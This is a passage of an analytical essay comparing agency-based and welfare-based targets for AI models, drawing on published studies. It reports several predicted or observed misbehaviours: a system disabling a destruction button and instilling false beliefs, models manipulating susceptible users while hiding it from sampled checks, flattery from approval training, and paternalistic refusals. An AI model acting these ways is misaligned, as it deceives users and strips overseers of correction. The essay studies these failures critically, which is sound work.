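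Cannell's reply to Goodhart's law also requires the person's goals to stay fixed while the assistant gathers power on their behalf. But the measure of empowerment does not depend on what those goals are. If the old man gave up chess and became interested only in money, his empowerment might well rise. Cannell expects that an AI system would eventually try to change aspects of people's minds to make them more capable, and thinks these changes would probably be in their long-term interest. That may be true of improving someone's memory, but it is much harder to believe of making him stop caring about his brother.

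### Protecting agency separately

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it isn't safe for AI systems just to do what people intend, because a system can influence those intentions, and people with simple, predictable wishes are easier to satisfy. They add that people can't rely on noticing that they are losing agency, because they can feel in control without being in control. In their simulations, an AI system could drastically change a person's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They conclude that preserving agency should be a separate goal for AI systems, since doing what people ask won't necessarily preserve it.

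Their formula adds up the value of every goal open to a person. To stop a gain in one goal from offsetting the loss of another, it multiplies the value of any goal whose value has fallen by a penalty factor. But the penalty has no effect on a goal that disappears completely, because zero times any penalty is still zero. Suppose chess is worth 4 to the old man and visiting his brother is worth 6. If the assistant raises chess to 12 by making the visits impossible, the total goes from 10 to 12, whatever the penalty. Subtracting a multiple of the loss would solve this. With a multiple of two, the total would be 12 − 2 × 6, or 0, and the assistant would leave the visits alone. The mistake is easy to correct on paper, but a strong optimiser would exploit this kind of mistake.

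Mitelut and colleagues also count only goals that promote wellbeing. This sensibly excludes options such as drinking bleach, but their assistant then needs a concept of welfare before it can measure agency. As a shortcut, they suggest checking actions against basic human rights.

### Counting goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace channel capacity with a measure based on goals. A goal is any condition that a person might want the world to meet. For each goal *g*, the system estimates *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate takes account of the person's mistakes and of what they expect other people to do. The person's power is then:

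Power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

The sum covers all the person's possible goals. Heitzig and Potham recommend squaring, which favours reliable options over a larger number of doubtful ones. Suppose a bus pass reliably gets the old man to any of four places. Leaving aside delays and staying at home, it gives him log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A taxi app covers eight places, but he gets it to work only half the time, so it gives him log₂ (8 × 0.5²), or 1 bit. The app's channel capacity could be 3 bits, because some series of taps leads to each of the eight places whether or not he can find it.

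The next step is to combine different people's power. If person *h* has power *I*ₕ, the total for everyone is:

Total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξ* × *I*ₕ)

The number *ξ* sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. Suppose *ξ* is 1, and the old man and his nurse each have one bit of power, like having one choice between two certain outcomes. Each person's term is ½, so the sum is 1 and the total is 0. If the assistant takes away the old man's only choice, his term alone becomes 1, and the total is below zero however much power the nurse gains.

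The protection weakens as more people benefit. With *ξ* at 1, large enough gains for two nurses could outweigh the old man's loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that the loss of someone's last bit can't be outweighed by gains to up to 2^*ξ* − 1 others who also start with one bit each. To protect him against gains by a million people, *ξ* would have to be about 20. The formula doesn't determine how high *ξ* should be, since that depends on how strongly one person's basic choices should be protected against benefits to everyone else.

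Finally, the system adds up the total over time, with extra weight on periods when people have little power. It then favours actions with higher scores without always taking the highest, which reduces the risk in the same way as choosing from the top 100 plans. Heitzig and Potham recommend this restraint because their measure "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power.

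Their analysis of simple cases predicts some appealing behaviour. The system would offer people a manageable number of options and sometimes ask them to confirm an order. For example, it would ask once before acting if the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and is only slightly impatient. It would also make binding promises about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

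Other predictions are less welcome. The system would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make cooperation harder. It could also gain more power for itself than for anyone else, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. Some of these predictions come from proofs about toy models and others from informal reasoning. Heitzig and Potham leave tests with real people to later research.

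### Options that nobody wants

A measure that ignores what people want counts trivial options the same as important ones. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to lay out a set of 28 dominoes in a row. If the old man has time to arrange them and each arrangement counts as a different state, the dominoes give him 98 bits of empowerment, compared with one bit for the door between his rooms. Klyubin and colleagues found a small version of this effect in an agent whose empowerment was highest near a box it could push around.

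An assistant could avoid the problem by describing the world more coarsely, so that all the domino arrangements count as one state, but then someone has to decide which differences are important. Heitzig and Potham also mention weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. This would make the dominoes nearly worthless, but the assistant would again have to infer what people want, and they may have stopped wanting things they think they can't have.

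People also give up options for good reasons. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer go wherever they like on holiday. An assistant optimised to keep their options open would have an incentive to discourage them from having the child, even if they had wanted one for years.

### Other people's power

An assistant that makes one person more powerful can make others less powerful. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated grids. They trained the assistant to help only the user, either by raising the user's effective empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. They then checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

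| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

To explain the large difference in the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. The empowering assistant calculated the user's options on the assumption that the bystander would move around, so it had less reason to stop the bystander. This favours empowerment over inferring goals, but the empowering assistant still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of the grids, which is a poor record for a system meant to protect agency.

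Some of these harms were failures to help. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box, though a random assistant sometimes would have. In other grids, the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach or blocked a narrow passage by standing in it.

Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. Someone has to decide how much the old man should give up for his neighbours, and it isn't obvious that the split should always be equal.

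### Capable but miserable

An assistant that optimises only for what the old man can do has no reason to relieve suffering that doesn't limit him. Suppose a tablet would take away his hip pain but leave him a little slow and drowsy. If he can walk just as far without it, the tablet lowers his empowerment, and the assistant would withhold it. It would likewise respond to his grief or loneliness only if they stopped him from getting things done.

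If he asked for the tablet and the assistant refused, he would lose an option, and a good measure of agency should count that as a loss. But the loss might be small compared with the alertness he keeps, so the assistant might still refuse. To prevent this, the builders would have to give special protection to his control over his own body, and their reason for doing so would probably involve his welfare.

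Maximising agency can also lead to the paternalism its supporters want to avoid. Suppose the old man has 3 bits of empowerment if he uses the stairs and 2.9 if he doesn't, but using them carries a 10% chance of a fall that would leave him with 1 bit. Using the stairs would then give him an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 bits, which is less than 2.9, so the assistant would block them. His wish to keep his old bedroom wouldn't enter the calculation. Heitzig and Potham expect something similar from their system, which would give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they most probably wouldn't. An assistant that protected the old man's decisions, without maximising his future options, would fit a second handrail and let him decide whether to use the stairs.

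### Learning what is good for people

Instead of a formula, builders who aim at welfare usually propose a learned model. In the ETHICS benchmark, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, one task consisted of pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by how pleasant they would be. For example, making a cup of tea is more pleasant than making one and spilling it on your foot. A language model gave each scenario a number, *U*, and predicted the ranking from the difference:

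P(*a* is more pleasant than *b*) = *σ*(*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*))

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The best model at the time ranked about 82% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only about 67% of a harder set filtered to keep pairs that models tended to get wrong. Today's models are far better at such tasks, but the gap matters for Goodhart's law because an optimiser, like that filter, selects for cases the model gets wrong.

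Mazeika and colleagues took a similar approach to video in *How Would the Viewer Feel?* in 2022. They collected people's emotional responses to more than 60,000 short videos and trained models to predict those responses and rank videos by how pleasant they were. The models predict the feelings of viewers rather than those of the people on screen, and the two can differ. For example, a video of someone slipping on ice may amuse viewers but not the person who slipped.

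When the Center for AI Safety optimised texts hard for a score learned from comparisons like these, it produced texts that models preferred to saving a human life. The comparisons were between fairly ordinary conversations, but the highest scores went to texts that nobody would have thought to include.

### Smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned to set the goal of more intelligent machines. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system with such a goal might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. The training examples would all have been real smiles, so they would not have taught the system to exclude such pictures.

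Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which wouldn't mistake a molecule for a face. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's example, since modern models can easily distinguish a drawing of a smile from a happy person. But a better recogniser would still make other mistakes. It might reject molecules and drawings but accept the old man as happy when a drug makes him really smile, or accept real contentment that depends on a lie. Each improvement removes the errors people have thought of, but the optimiser keeps searching for others.

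A system can also know the difference and still pursue a cruder goal. A capable assistant could understand that the old man was smiling only because of the drug and give it to him anyway, because its training rewarded the smile.

### Rewarding a concept of flourishing

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) proposes rewarding the system based on its own learned concept of human flourishing. The system would first learn about the world by watching many videos. People would mark the moments that show human flourishing or in which someone says the words "human flourishing", and researchers would use these labels to find the pattern of activations that corresponds to the concept. They would then reward the system for each thought in proportion to how strongly it activates that pattern. The system should come to find the idea of human flourishing attractive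 and make plans to bring it about.

This seems to invite self-deception, since the system could get its reward by convincing itself that everyone is flourishing. Byrnes replies that an agent judges such plans by its present values. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't protect it from a supervillain by training himself to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle on his ceiling, because he would foresee that the real moon would still be in danger. A reader of the plan pointed out that people often fool themselves about what they care about. Byrnes's reply is convincing for deliberate self-deception, but less so for gradual drift, in which the system gets used to thinking about flourishing in ways that happen to be more rewarding.

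Byrnes also asks whether the researchers would have found the right pattern. The one they found might instead represent people saying "human flourishing", or people saying it in a video. Researchers can't fully separate these possibilities using labels from videos, just as they can't separate independence from health using stories about independent old people. They could look for thoughts that activate the pattern when nobody is flourishing, but they would have to find the relevant cases before the system did.

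Byrnes presents the plan as something to try in an emergency, and doesn't know whether it would lead to a future much better than today's world. Interest in the plan's aim has grown since then. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, takes up human flourishing as a purpose for AI.

### Approval and flattery

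Companies already train chatbots on whether users like the answers, which is a simple proxy for users' welfare. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

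Users' judgement doesn't correct the problem, because people often like being flattered. In a 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as higher in quality and had more trust in the models that gave them. If the old man told such a model that he had stopped speaking to his brother over a borrowed ladder, it would probably tell him he was right, and he would probably rate the answer highly.

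Stronger training on approval can lead models to manipulate users, which is worse than flattery. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found this in models trained on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might therefore miss the manipulation.

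Mitelut and colleagues write that systems trained on human judgement look for the best solutions they can "get away with". *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* goes further, arguing that a system that single-mindedly wanted people to be pleased with its answer would try to convince them it was correct, whether or not it was. If the system wanted them to be pleased in the long run, it would have a reason to take control of them and change what pleases them. This argument assumes a ruthless system, which present chatbots aren't, but the manipulation of simulated users is a step in that direction.

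Approval is an especially poor measure of welfare, so these failures don't show that every welfare target would fail. Agency targets can also fail in this way. If builders trained an assistant to make the old man say he felt in charge of his life, it could learn to offer him choices between options it had already selected and praise him for deciding.

### When the concept is slightly wrong

Small mistakes in the two concepts lead to matching kinds of harm.

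| Mistake | If the target is agency | If the target is welfare |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out part of what matters | He can do a lot but is in pain | He is comfortable but decides nothing |
| It mistakes the sign for the thing | He feels in charge but isn't | He looks happy but isn't |
| It gives too much weight to trivial things | He has thousands of options he doesn't want | He has a constant supply of shallow pleasures |
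| It covers the wrong people | He gains power at his neighbours' expense | The assistant serves whoever's feelings it measures |

Neither target is clearly worse if the system optimises hard enough and nobody can intervene. Suppose an assistant has ten hours a week to divide between an old man's comfort and his power to run his own life, and the value of his week is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split gives 5 × 5, or 25. If the assistant's target leaves out comfort, it spends all ten hours on his power, which gives 10 × 0, or 0. Leaving out his power also gives 0.

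A man with a lot of power and no comfort can use some of that power to get comfort, by ringing the doctor, hiring a cleaner or telling the assistant to do things differently. If he can trade one for the other freely, he can get back to 25 on his own. A man who is comfortable but powerless can't make the opposite trade, and if the assistant has made him content, he may not want to. Mistakes made in optimising for agency are therefore easier to recover from, as long as they leave the person able to notice them and change course.

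This advantage depends on three conditions. The assistant has to let him use his power even when doing so leaves him with fewer options, whereas a system that maximised his future options would count the doctor's bill as a loss. He also has to be capable of using his power, which he may not be if he is severely depressed or has dementia. Most importantly, the mistake mustn't affect his control over the assistant. If its concept of agency treats feeling in charge as being in charge, or leads it to disable its own off switch for his benefit, he can no longer correct its other mistakes.

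Builders can give a welfare target some of the same protection by adding a rule that the old man can always overrule the assistant. This rule protects only part of his agency, but it may be much easier to specify than a measure of all his options. The rule would have to limit what the assistant may do. If it were just another item in the score, a large enough gain in apparent happiness could outweigh it.

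Nobody seems to have directly compared optimising for agency with optimising for welfare. Researchers could train two assistants in the same simulated household, one to raise a learned score for the resident's power and the other to raise a learned score for their welfare, with the same error rate in their training labels. They could then gradually increase the optimisation and have people judge the results, both with and without a working way for the resident to object. If agency's advantage comes mainly from the ability to object, most of it should disappear when the resident cannot object.
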